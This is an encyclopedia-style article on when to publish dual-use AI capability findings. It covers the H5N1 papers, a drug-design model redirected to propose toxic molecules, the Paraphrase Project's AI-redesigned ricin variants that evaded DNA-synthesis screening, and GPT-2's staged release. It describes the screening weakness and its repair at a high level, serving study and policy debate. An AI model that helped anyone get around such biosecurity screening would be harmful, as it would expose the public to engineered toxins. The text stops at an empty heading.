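# Delayed public disclosure of dual-use findings about AI capabilities

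## What a dual-use finding is and how it reaches the public

A dual-use finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something useful for both protection and serious harm. The clearest example is a system that finds software flaws, which helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 review, describes a model that designs antibodies against influenza and could equally help someone make a virus better able to bind to human cells. Researchers, companies and governments sometimes learn of such capabilities months before the public does, and the public often hears only part of what they know.

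Biologists were debating dual-use research long before AI developers were. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, defined it as work with "the potential for both benevolent and malevolent applications". The board reserved the label "dual-use research of concern" for work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops or the environment. In 2023 a US executive order extended the term "dual-use" to AI. According to *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

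*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, notes that AI capabilities that threaten public safety may also serve defence, including defence against other AI systems. This protective use makes it hard to decide when to disclose a finding, because the people who could use it to protect others need to hear about it, but other people usually hear about it too.

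### Findings, releases and forecasts

A finding is separate from the release of a model and can come before or after it. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that built an open model of genomes and, as a precaution, left certain viruses out of its training data. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on viruses of that kind. The finding that the precaution achieved little therefore came after the release. A company may also report a test result for a model it has not released. Release affects when findings are disclosed mainly because developers usually publish their tests in a *system card*, a document that comes out with the new model.

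A finding, unlike a forecast, requires a test of a particular system at a particular time. Pannu and colleagues' claim that future models may let users design pathogens unlike any in nature is a forecast. Some tests are automated question sets. In others, called red-teaming, people or other models try to draw harmful behaviour out of the system. The most demanding tests are studies of *uplift*, which is how much AI help improves a person's performance compared with other tools such as the internet.

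Some of these tests provide stronger evidence of danger than others. Someone with a competent written plan for an attack would still need equipment, hands-on skill and time to carry it out. Findings also become outdated quickly. Two small studies from late 2023 and early 2024, which Pannu and colleagues cite, found that using AI models gave no statistically significant gain in attack planning over web search. Those models dated from mid-2023, so the results provide almost no information about the models of 2026.

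### Four dates

Four dates describe any disclosure:

- *t*₁, when someone made the finding;
- *t*₂, when people able to act on it heard of it;
- *t*₃, when the public first heard of it;
- *t*₄, when outsiders could check it, because they had the methods, the data or enough access to run the test themselves.

The *disclosure lag* is *t*₃ − *t*₁, the time between the finding and its first public mention. The dates may not follow the order of the list. For example, a scientist may tell a journalist before telling the health ministry. *t*₄ may also never occur.

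A disclosure can be late, partial, or both. It is late when the lag is long. It is partial when *t*₃ has passed and *t*₄ has not, or when the public statement covers only some of what the finder knows. If a company announces within a week that its model can break a common kind of encryption, but never publishes the test, the disclosure is prompt but partial. If the company waits a year and then publishes everything, the disclosure is late but complete. The two faults also need different remedies. A short, honest statement is enough to end the delay, but it doesn't help an outsider check whether the claim is true.

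In practice, *t*₁ is the hardest date to establish. A capability tends to show up first as an odd result, then as a repeated one, and only the finder knows when they became sure it was real. Outsiders therefore often count from the earliest date anyone mentioned, which gives a minimum for the lag.

### Information hazards, headlines and details

The main argument for delay depends on the idea of an *information hazard*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He set aside the harm that false beliefs do. He also did not weigh the hazards he catalogued against the benefits of information, so calling a finding an information hazard does not settle whether it should be published.

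Most proposals for partial disclosure split a finding in two. The *headline finding* is the bare statement that a capability or weakness exists. The *operational detail* is the methods, data or code that would let a reader reproduce or exploit it. The hope is that publishing only the headline will warn people without helping them do harm.

Bostrom's categories suggest that separating a headline finding from its operational detail reduces the danger but does not remove it. Operational detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, is a data hazard. The headline can be an idea hazard, since merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb works helps anyone deciding whether to build one. An attention hazard exists even when every fact is already public, because a prominent warning about one way of doing harm shortens an adversary's search through the possibilities. Silence is also risky,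 because an adversary who notices that something is being concealed may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considered dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

There is little evidence so far on how cleanly a finding's headline can be separated from its detail. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, collected 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They narrowed these by keyword to 2,361 and had a language model score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent. The model flagged 232 for content close to official categories of concern. Authors put their headlines in titles and abstracts, so a fair number of headlines seem to contain sensitive material. But that share comes from papers already selected by keyword, no large panel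 of human experts checked the scores, and the main model's repeated scores were consistent enough to support even tentative conclusions for only eight of the 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues also say that they mapped available information and did not measure anyone's ability to use it.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

The best-documented attempt to publish a dual-use finding's main result without its details concerned a virus, not AI. H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people. World Health Organization (WHO) figures at the time showed that it killed about 60% of the people it infected, although *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that the count omits anyone who fell ill and never saw a doctor. Until 2011, scientists did not know whether the virus could become able to spread between mammals. Two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands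 and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, then showed that modified viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The findings gave health officials reason to treat a natural H5N1 pandemic as possible, but the papers might also have helped someone start one.

Fouchier reported his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. He described the virus as probably among the most dangerous anyone could make, which helped draw press coverage. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts the headlines and the objections from biosecurity experts that followed, at a time when the public could not read the manuscripts.

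The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. It had no legal authority over them and could only advise, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. On 20 December 2011 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the board's advice that the journals *Science* and *Nature* should print the general conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government would work on a secure way to pass those details to people with a legitimate need for them. The board members defended their advice on 31 January 2012 in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude", believed that the basic result alone would give society most of the benefit, and acknowledged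 that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before.

Both journals agreed, *Science* on the condition that the government write a plan for getting the missing parts to the scientists who needed them. In January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this line of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and on 29 and 30 March the board met again and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had made some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons: the revised papers did not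 seem to enable misuse in the near term, the mutations might help officials who track the virus in the wild, and American secrecy could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was still "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that surveillance programmes could use the mutation data soon, since natural viruses might evolve along other paths.

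The director of the NIH and the US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April 2012, as The Scientist reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the National Academies' timeline.

The majority's view of the revised papers gives some support to reading the reversal as an admission that the first advice was a mistake. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a different explanation. He said the board had learned that redaction could not work, because no good international channel existed for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency was willing to run one. If the papers were safer than they first looked, withholding was unnecessary, but if the problem was the lack of a channel, withholding may have been right in principle and impossible in practice, and a working channel would revive the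 case for it. Both the majority and the minority of the NSABB asked the government to build one.

### The toxic-molecule paper, 2022

The second precedent involves AI. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, accepted an invitation to speak about misuse at a conference convened by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. To prepare, the company's scientists tested what their molecule-generating software would do if directed to seek toxicity. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules above their chosen threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They wrote that the idea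 that their trade could serve such a purpose "had never previously struck us".

The researchers published their main finding but withheld the details of their approach, which only the journal's reviewers could see. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of talk slides by Ekins, the company's chief executive, describes how the paper was published. Spiez Laboratory approved it before submission. The researchers censored the text themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the researchers. By 18 March 2022 the general press had the story, in articles such as Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

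The finding is narrower than that headline, because nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, notes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model but did not prove that the particular structures were toxic. The paper's authors were careful, but a reader could still come away with the false belief that AI had produced 40,000 chemical weapons.

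Governments still responded. Ekins lists contacts with the White House in March 2022, a talk in June to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials), an invitation to present to a US defence agency in August, and a phone call from the FBI. So a headline without operational detail was enough to get officials' attention. It is harder to tell from this list whether they took any protective action. Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published.

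Set against the four dates, the two cases look quite unlike each other.

| | H5N1 papers | Toxic-molecule paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finding made | By September 2011 | In preparation for the 2021 conference |
| People able to act heard | Autumn 2011, at the board's review | 2021, at the conference |
| Public first heard | September 2011 | March 2022 |
| Outsiders could check | 2 May and 22 June 2012 | Journal reviewers only |

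The public heard about Fouchier's H5N1 result before the board had reviewed it, and about nine months before specialists could examine a paper. Almost all of the dispute over redaction took place in those months. The molecule paper has a disclosure lag of at least five months and no fourth date marking when it reached ordinary readers. The researchers behind it told weapons-control specialists first, so they had advice on the text before the press arrived, which the flu researchers did not have.

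### Who controls what

Company teams have the most control over findings because they choose which tests to run on an unreleased model, hold the results, and decide when to write them up. They can also publish without a journal. At a workshop that the National Academies recorded in *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the computational biologist Anthony Gitter said that many developers of biological AI tools care little for publications and post models and results on their own websites. Epstein points out that the 2024 US policy on dangerous biological research, like those before it, applies only to research that the government funds, not to privately funded work.

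Outside evaluators, who test models for developers or governments, choose their own methods and draw their own conclusions. But they depend on others for access to anything unreleased, and the terms of that access can limit what they publish. Academics have more freedom over timing because they can post a preprint the day they finish it, without the stricter screening that some journals apply.

Journals control the final text and publication date of the papers they publish, but few had prepared for decisions about dual-use research when the H5N1 manuscripts arrived. In a survey that Holtcamp describes, 155 of 400 life-science journals replied, and 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers. Reviewers can matter as much as editors. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience told the workshop about the review of the Paraphrase Project, a Microsoft-led study of whether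 AI-redesigned proteins can evade the screening of DNA orders. Reviewers' opinions ranged widely, and those with the least tolerance for risk had outsized influence because details were cut until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale found that his outside experts agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to consider concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. Diggans concluded that the field lacks shared norms about what counts as a significant information hazard. The contrast between the two accounts supports his conclusion, and the instructions given to reviewers may determine how much the public reads.

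Government institutes receive findings, run their own tests and give advice. They often have less power over publication than outsiders assume. The NSABB could not have stopped either flu paper. The United States can classify American research but not anyone else's, as the biologist Ron Atlas told Holtcamp.

### Where the positions part

There are three competing views on what all these people should do with a finding. The first is that they should hold it back until defences are ready. This follows the software security practice of *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder of a weakness first tells those who can repair it, then tells the public after a repair or a fixed deadline. The second is that they should publish early and in enough detail for others to check, because defenders and voters cannot respond to what they have not heard and should not have to take a company's word. The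 third is that they should tell governments and trusted groups first. Many who hold this view would combine it with *tiered access*, in which everyone gets a summary and only vetted applicants get the sensitive material. The NSABB wanted roughly this arrangement in 2011 but could not set it up.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how much of the delay in practice is for safety, since commercial secrecy and slow review also keep findings unpublished. They disagree about how much time a delay gives defenders before *rediscovery*, when someone else independently reaches the withheld finding, and whether defenders use that time. They also disagree about how long *misconceptions* persist and whether they lean toward alarm or complacency. A misconception here is a belief about a present capability or risk that the best evidence, published or not, contradicts. The answers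 to these questions can greatly change someone's position on delay. For example, someone who accepts everything Bostrom wrote about information hazards but expects rediscovery within weeks has little reason to keep a finding secret for a year.

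## The case for holding back until defences are ready

Those who favour holding a finding back start from the premise that publication is irreversible, because readers cannot be made to forget what they have read. If withholding the finding proves to be a mistake, the finder can still publish it later, and only the time in between is lost.

Fixing a weakness also tends to take longer than exploiting it. Someone has to design, test and distribute the fix, and each defender stays exposed until they install it. An attacker needs only one usable detail and one target that has not installed the fix. Early publication gives both sides the information at the same time, and the attacker can often use it first.

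If the finder publishes a weakness before defenders have repaired it, any reader can exploit it until the repair is finished. Waiting for the repair prevents this, but anyone who discovers the weakness independently can still exploit it in the meantime, so a delay is most useful when rediscovery is slow. A delay also helps only if a repair is possible and the finder can reach the people who can make it without telling everyone else.

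### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software engineers have turned this argument into a routine. Coordinated disclosure usually runs as follows:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. If several companies share the flaw, a coordinator such as a computer emergency response team (CERT) may pass the report on.
2. The maintainer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch, a change to the program that removes it.
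3. The maintainer releases the patch with a short notice that tells users what to update and gives little help to an attacker.
4. Users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, so that others can check the repair and look for similar flaws.

The usual deadline for going public is 90 days from discovery, though finders tend to count from their first report to the maintainer. If a patch comes out, the full details commonly follow about 45 days later. The 90-day limit puts pressure on the maintainer, who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for as long as nobody outside knew about it. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, which takes many of them weeks. Attackers can start work the day the patch appears, because comparing the old program with the new one shows where the flaw is.

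The deadline makes the software practice stricter than "until defences are ready" suggests. Of the four dates, *t*₂ follows *t*₁ almost at once, and *t*₃ comes within about three months even if the maintainer has done nothing. Engineers who follow the convention accept that they will sometimes publish an unrepaired flaw, because they think promising indefinite silence would leave more flaws unrepaired. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also puts defenders first. In April 2026 it gave selected defenders the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws.

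### The Paraphrase Project

The fullest attempt to apply this routine to an AI finding in biology is the Paraphrase Project, the Microsoft-led study whose reviewers disagreed widely about risk. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare orders with known toxins and pathogens, and Horvitz worried that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that this screening would miss it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts how he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. The variants went undetected. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested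 it on 10,000 variants and it caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

At the workshop in October 2023, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told Horvitz and Wittmann that they probably did not want to distribute their paper. They shared it with a few trusted contacts instead. Two years later, Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that a White House biosecurity official had called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In software, a zero day is a flaw that defenders do not know about, so they have had no days to respond.

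Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and set up a response group modelled on a computer emergency response team (CERT). Beal pressed the question of whom the group could safely tell. They reasoned that they could include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is sensible, because operational detail is hazardous only to the extent that it saves someone work.

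Wittmann said on the podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But the team had tested that patch only on ricin, and a fix for one toxin might not work on others. So they widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the whole confidential phase lasted ten months. In about July 2024 the team told the rest of the industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA makers. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, recalled that members were grateful to hear about the weakness and the fix at the same time.

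In December 2024, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues described the weakness and the repair in a public preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

| Date | Who learned of it | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
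| October 2023 | Two DNA suppliers and a few officials, then makers of screening software | The weakness, with test sequences |
| About July 2024 | DNA makers in the consortium | The weakness, patch details and where to get the updates |
| December 2024 | Anyone | That the weakness existed, and how well the patched tools performed |
| 2 October 2025 | Anyone, with further material for vetted applicants | A fuller account, with the most sensitive data and code held back |

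The disclosure lag was therefore about 14 months, although accounts of the project often give a figure of two years. The headline finding was still late by the software convention. Ninety days from October 2023 ended in January 2024, and 45 days from the first patch ended a little before that, so the public learned of the finding about a year later than it would have learned of an ordinary software flaw. It may be fairer to count from July 2024, when the tested patches had reached the whole industry. Forty-five days from then ended by mid-September, which makes the preprint roughly three months late.

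Wittmann said the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. His figures are roughly consistent with the ten months Microsoft gives for the confidential phase, since some of that work must have overlapped. By either account, repair took up less than half of the two years that ended with the *Science* paper. The project is good evidence that a short period of silence can let defenders act first, but it gives much weaker support for the rest of the delay, most of which the team spent working out a procedure that did not yet exist.

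### What the repair caught and what it missed

The four screening programs in the wider test performed very differently before the repair. Two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most variants through, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged about 23% of the variants, and that in some cases every ricin variant went undetected.

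Ticong gives an average detection rate of 72% after the repair, while the preprint gives 97%. The lower figure appears to cover every variant the team generated, including many that would probably never fold into a working protein. The higher one covers only the variants that computer measures marked as more likely to behave like the original. The 97% is the better guide to safety, because a variant that does nothing is not much of a threat. However, it depends on those computer measures being right about which variants matter.

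That leaves about 3% of the more plausible variants undetected, averaged across programs. Only three of the four makers updated their software, and a customer who wants to avoid detection can choose a supplier with worse screening than average. Ticong notes that some suppliers do not screen orders at all. Secrecy about AI redesign gives no protection against their customers, who have no need to disguise what they order.

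Partial coverage can still deter people if they don't know where the gaps are. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that screening can work with less than full coverage as long as outsiders can't tell which providers screen. This is a reason to withhold the name of the worst-performing supplier or program even after any flaws could have been patched, though customers would want that information when choosing a screening program.

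### Whether the variants were dangerous

The team did all of this on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so it has not been shown that any of the redesigned toxins would be toxic. In *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that laboratory work would be an important reality check but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that getting from a sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs might be impractical to make.

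*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) later used harmless proteins as stand-ins to try to find out how serious the weakness had been. The results suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that keeps its function and is also different enough to escape the patched software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) put four patched programs through a harder computer test. Two held up without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The paper concludes that patched screening works against the design tools now in wide use.

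This evidence can support either side. In October 2023 nobody knew whether the variants would work, and the asymmetry between silence and publication is strongest when the stakes are unknown and possibly very large. But the team may have spent two years guarding a weakness that few people could have exploited and hardly anyone wanted to. Diggans told NPR that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". Software companies face attackers every day, so a month of exposure does known and steady harm. In biology, the case for delay depends on a small chance of a very bad outcome, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance.

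### How secret the finding was

The general idea was public long before the preprint. Baker and Church (2024) discussed security in protein design in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, a *Science* editorial published in January 2024, three months after the first test. The Tech lists David Baker among those who ran the original ricin test, so he probably knew of a specific failure that he could not yet discuss. By March, Hunter (2024) had reported in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that scientists and security experts feared terrorists or criminals might abuse such tools. He also described Baker and Church's proposal to collect and store the DNA sequences behind artificial proteins for use in screening. A reader of either piece could have guessed that screening might fail, but the team withheld its proof of the failure in 2024.

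They revealed that secret in December. From then on, anyone could learn from the preprint's abstract that some tools had been unable to reliably detect redesigned sequences, and that the rate was 97% after the patches. The *Science* paper restored much of the information that the preprint had left out, according to Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on DNA screening. So the team released the finding in stages, and published the more detailed account after the patches had spread.

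The wider public was the last to notice the work. NPR called it "a new study" in October 2025, ten months after the preprint appeared. An attacker capable of using the information is more likely than most voters to read preprints, so those ten months of obscurity delayed public discussion but did little for security.

After October 2025, the only material still secret was the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the software had caught, and the code that produced them. The underlying tools were open to anyone, and Beal's group had assumed that a well-equipped expert could repeat the experiment in hours. Withholding the secret material hinders someone who lacks that expertise but could use a finished list. It does little against a capable state. According to Ticong, Drew Endy of Stanford warned that attention to software flaws could distract from the possibility of secret state weapons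 programmes.

### Tiered access through IBBIS

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the team's first submission as too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz said on the podcast that the reviewers wanted some of the sensitive details he and his colleagues had withheld. This request was awkward because the information that lets a scientist repeat an experiment will often let an attacker repeat it too.

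The solution was tiered access, which the US biosecurity board had wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2011 but had no organisation to run. Anyone can read the paper. A researcher who wants more applies to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian explained that the authors sorted the sensitive material by how much work it would save someone who meant harm:

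- the redesigned protein sequences;
- those sequences together with the record of whether screening software had flagged them;
- the code for the whole process.

Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS aims to approve most applicants who belong to a recognisable institution or have a good reason for access, and it gives rejected applicants its reasons so that they can appeal. The scheme has rules for releasing material once the risk has fallen and for passing the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment meant to keep the scheme running permanently. Microsoft Research believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement for an information hazard.

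Wittmann and colleagues have since used the same arrangement for the sensitive data from their 2026 study. The arrangement is weaker on independence, because Alexanian is both the technical lead at IBBIS and an author of the paper, and the company that led the research funded the organisation that decides who may examine the data. Nothing suggests that these ties have distorted any decision, but a critic who wants to test the 97% figure on the original sequences needs permission from a body with ties to the people who reported it.

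### The unilateralist's curse

Holding back works only if everyone who knows the secret holds back. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous result. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The person most likely to act is the one whose estimate is too optimistic by the widest margin. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone in it is badly over-optimistic, even if nobody is reckless.

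The arithmetic is simple. Suppose *n* people hold a finding that they ought to keep back, and each wrongly decides to publish with independent probability *p*. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the finding gets out is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each holder of a finding has a 5% chance (*p* = 0.05) of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% with ten holders and about 64% with 20. To bring the risk for a group of ten down to 5%, each member's error rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

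Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each person give weight to the group's judgement. Someone who finds that they alone want to publish should ask why nobody else does. Voting is one way to take the group's judgement into account. If ten holders agree to publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of wrongful release falls to about three in a million, assuming the same error rate and independence as before.

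Real groups will not match these figures, because their members' errors are rarely independent. People who have read the same evidence and talked to each other tend to make the same mistakes. This brings the 40% down towards 5%, since ten people who always agree are no more likely to publish than one. It also makes voting much less reliable than calculated, because a majority can make the same mistake.

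The Paraphrase team avoided the curse by deciding together. The paper had 12 authors, and company executives and officials also knew of the finding. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz describes a cohesive group that met regularly for months, and Diggans says they kept the finding quiet until they knew how to fix the problem. Ron Fouchier, by contrast, announced his H5N1 result at a conference before the US board had reviewed it, and after that the board could only argue about the details. Whether he was wrong to announce it then is still disputed.

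### When any one holder can refuse

The same formula applies when publication needs everyone's consent. Suppose a finding would do more good than harm, but each of ten holders wrongly refuses with probability 0.05. The chance that the group suppresses the finding is then about 40%. A unanimity rule therefore favours the most cautious member of a group, whereas letting any one person publish favours the least cautious. Diggans's complaint about the most cautious reviewers of his paper is close to the unanimity case.

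The Paraphrase team could easily have published nothing. Alexanian recalled that the people they consulted held strong and opposing views. Some thought nobody should ever share information of this kind because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. If every adviser had held a veto, the information would not have been shared. *Science* did have a veto, and used it against a paper with too little detail.

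Suppressing the work would have had a drawback, because researchers who withhold their evidence may fail to persuade the people they want to warn. Alexanian said that in January 2025 scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design told her they found the work more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, because it contained data. Some of those earlier papers had probably left their data out for fear of information hazards. Secrecy also meant that, until July 2024, any DNA maker outside the original group whose software had not received an early patch was accepting orders without knowing of the weakness.

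The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for deciding together, and does not by itself favour silence. A group that votes, with no vetoes, has some protection against both wrongly publishing a finding and wrongly withholding it. Those who hold a finding and favour delay can use the curse to criticise a colleague who publishes alone, but the same criticism applies to a colleague who blocks everyone else from publishing.

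### Findings without a patch

Horvitz imagined screening software that would update in the background, much as Windows does. The comparison suits the Paraphrase Project because the repair was to software that a few companies maintained and could change within weeks, without their customers having to do anything. Alexanian also pointed out that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until someone physically makes it, so defenders can put a safeguard at the point of production.

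If a finding shows how a virus could spread more easily or escape existing immunity, the defence may be a vaccine or drug that scientists must develop and test, manufacturers must produce, and enough people must accept. This takes far longer than the 90 days often allowed for fixing software, and it may never succeed. The board that advised redacting the H5N1 papers could not name a defence after which the journals might print the rest, so its advice had no natural end date.

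This leaves supporters of delay with a hard choice when no patch exists. If they keep the software deadline, the finding comes out while people are still defenceless. If they drop it, the finder can keep saying that defences are not ready, and nothing distinguishes coordinated disclosure from ordinary secrecy. A fixed date for reviewing the decision would help, but less than a fixed publication date, because the reviewers can keep postponing. Other controls can reduce the danger in the meantime. Diggans says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that a 2023 US executive order encourages equipment-makers to screen their customers too, which would add another layer of protection. But such measures lower the risk gradually, so there is no clear date when the problem is fixed.

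Even a software patch can stop working. Wittmann and colleagues expect current screening to lose its effectiveness as protein-design tools improve, and warn that it would fail against tools that can make working proteins with little resemblance to natural ones. Today's models seem largely unable to do that. Software that predicts what a sequence does, without relying on its resemblance to known threats, might detect such proteins, but no such system was ready for use as of July 2026. Diggans would like the Paraphrase study repeated every six months. If a repeat shows that screening no longer works against the new tools, the researchers will face the same decision Horvitz did in 2023, and they may not have a patch within two weeks.

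## The case for publishing early and in checkable detail

Advocates of early publication argue first that a finding may be wrong, and that outsiders can't find the mistakes if a company withholds its data. Private warnings reach only the defenders someone thought to include, leaving the rest exposed. While findings stay private, lawmakers also write rules without the evidence, and a company can profit from a claim about its own model that it never has to prove.

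These complaints concern different dates. A defender whom the finder left off the list needs the public to hear of the finding early (an early *t*₃), while someone who suspects an error needs outsiders to be able to check the finding early (an early *t*₄).

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fairly coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

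The headline finding therefore came out at once, and *t*₄ was the date that slipped. OpenAI shared the full model with selected partners from May, but other outsiders could not test it for nine months, while the company released larger and larger versions. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and give a rough measure of its size.)

| 2019 | Version released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
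| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2. It wrote in February that some researchers could already do so, and that it hoped to limit who did at first and give people time to discuss the implications. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

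Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to release his full-sized version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, did release their replication, between OpenAI's August and November releases. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied.

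In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was feasible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles beforehand.

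The last months of OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model probably had little effect on safety. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version public since August, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release it. By then anyone could also use the Brown students' copy. But a lack of misuse during the delay does not show that an immediate release would have been harmless.

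### What each side concluded

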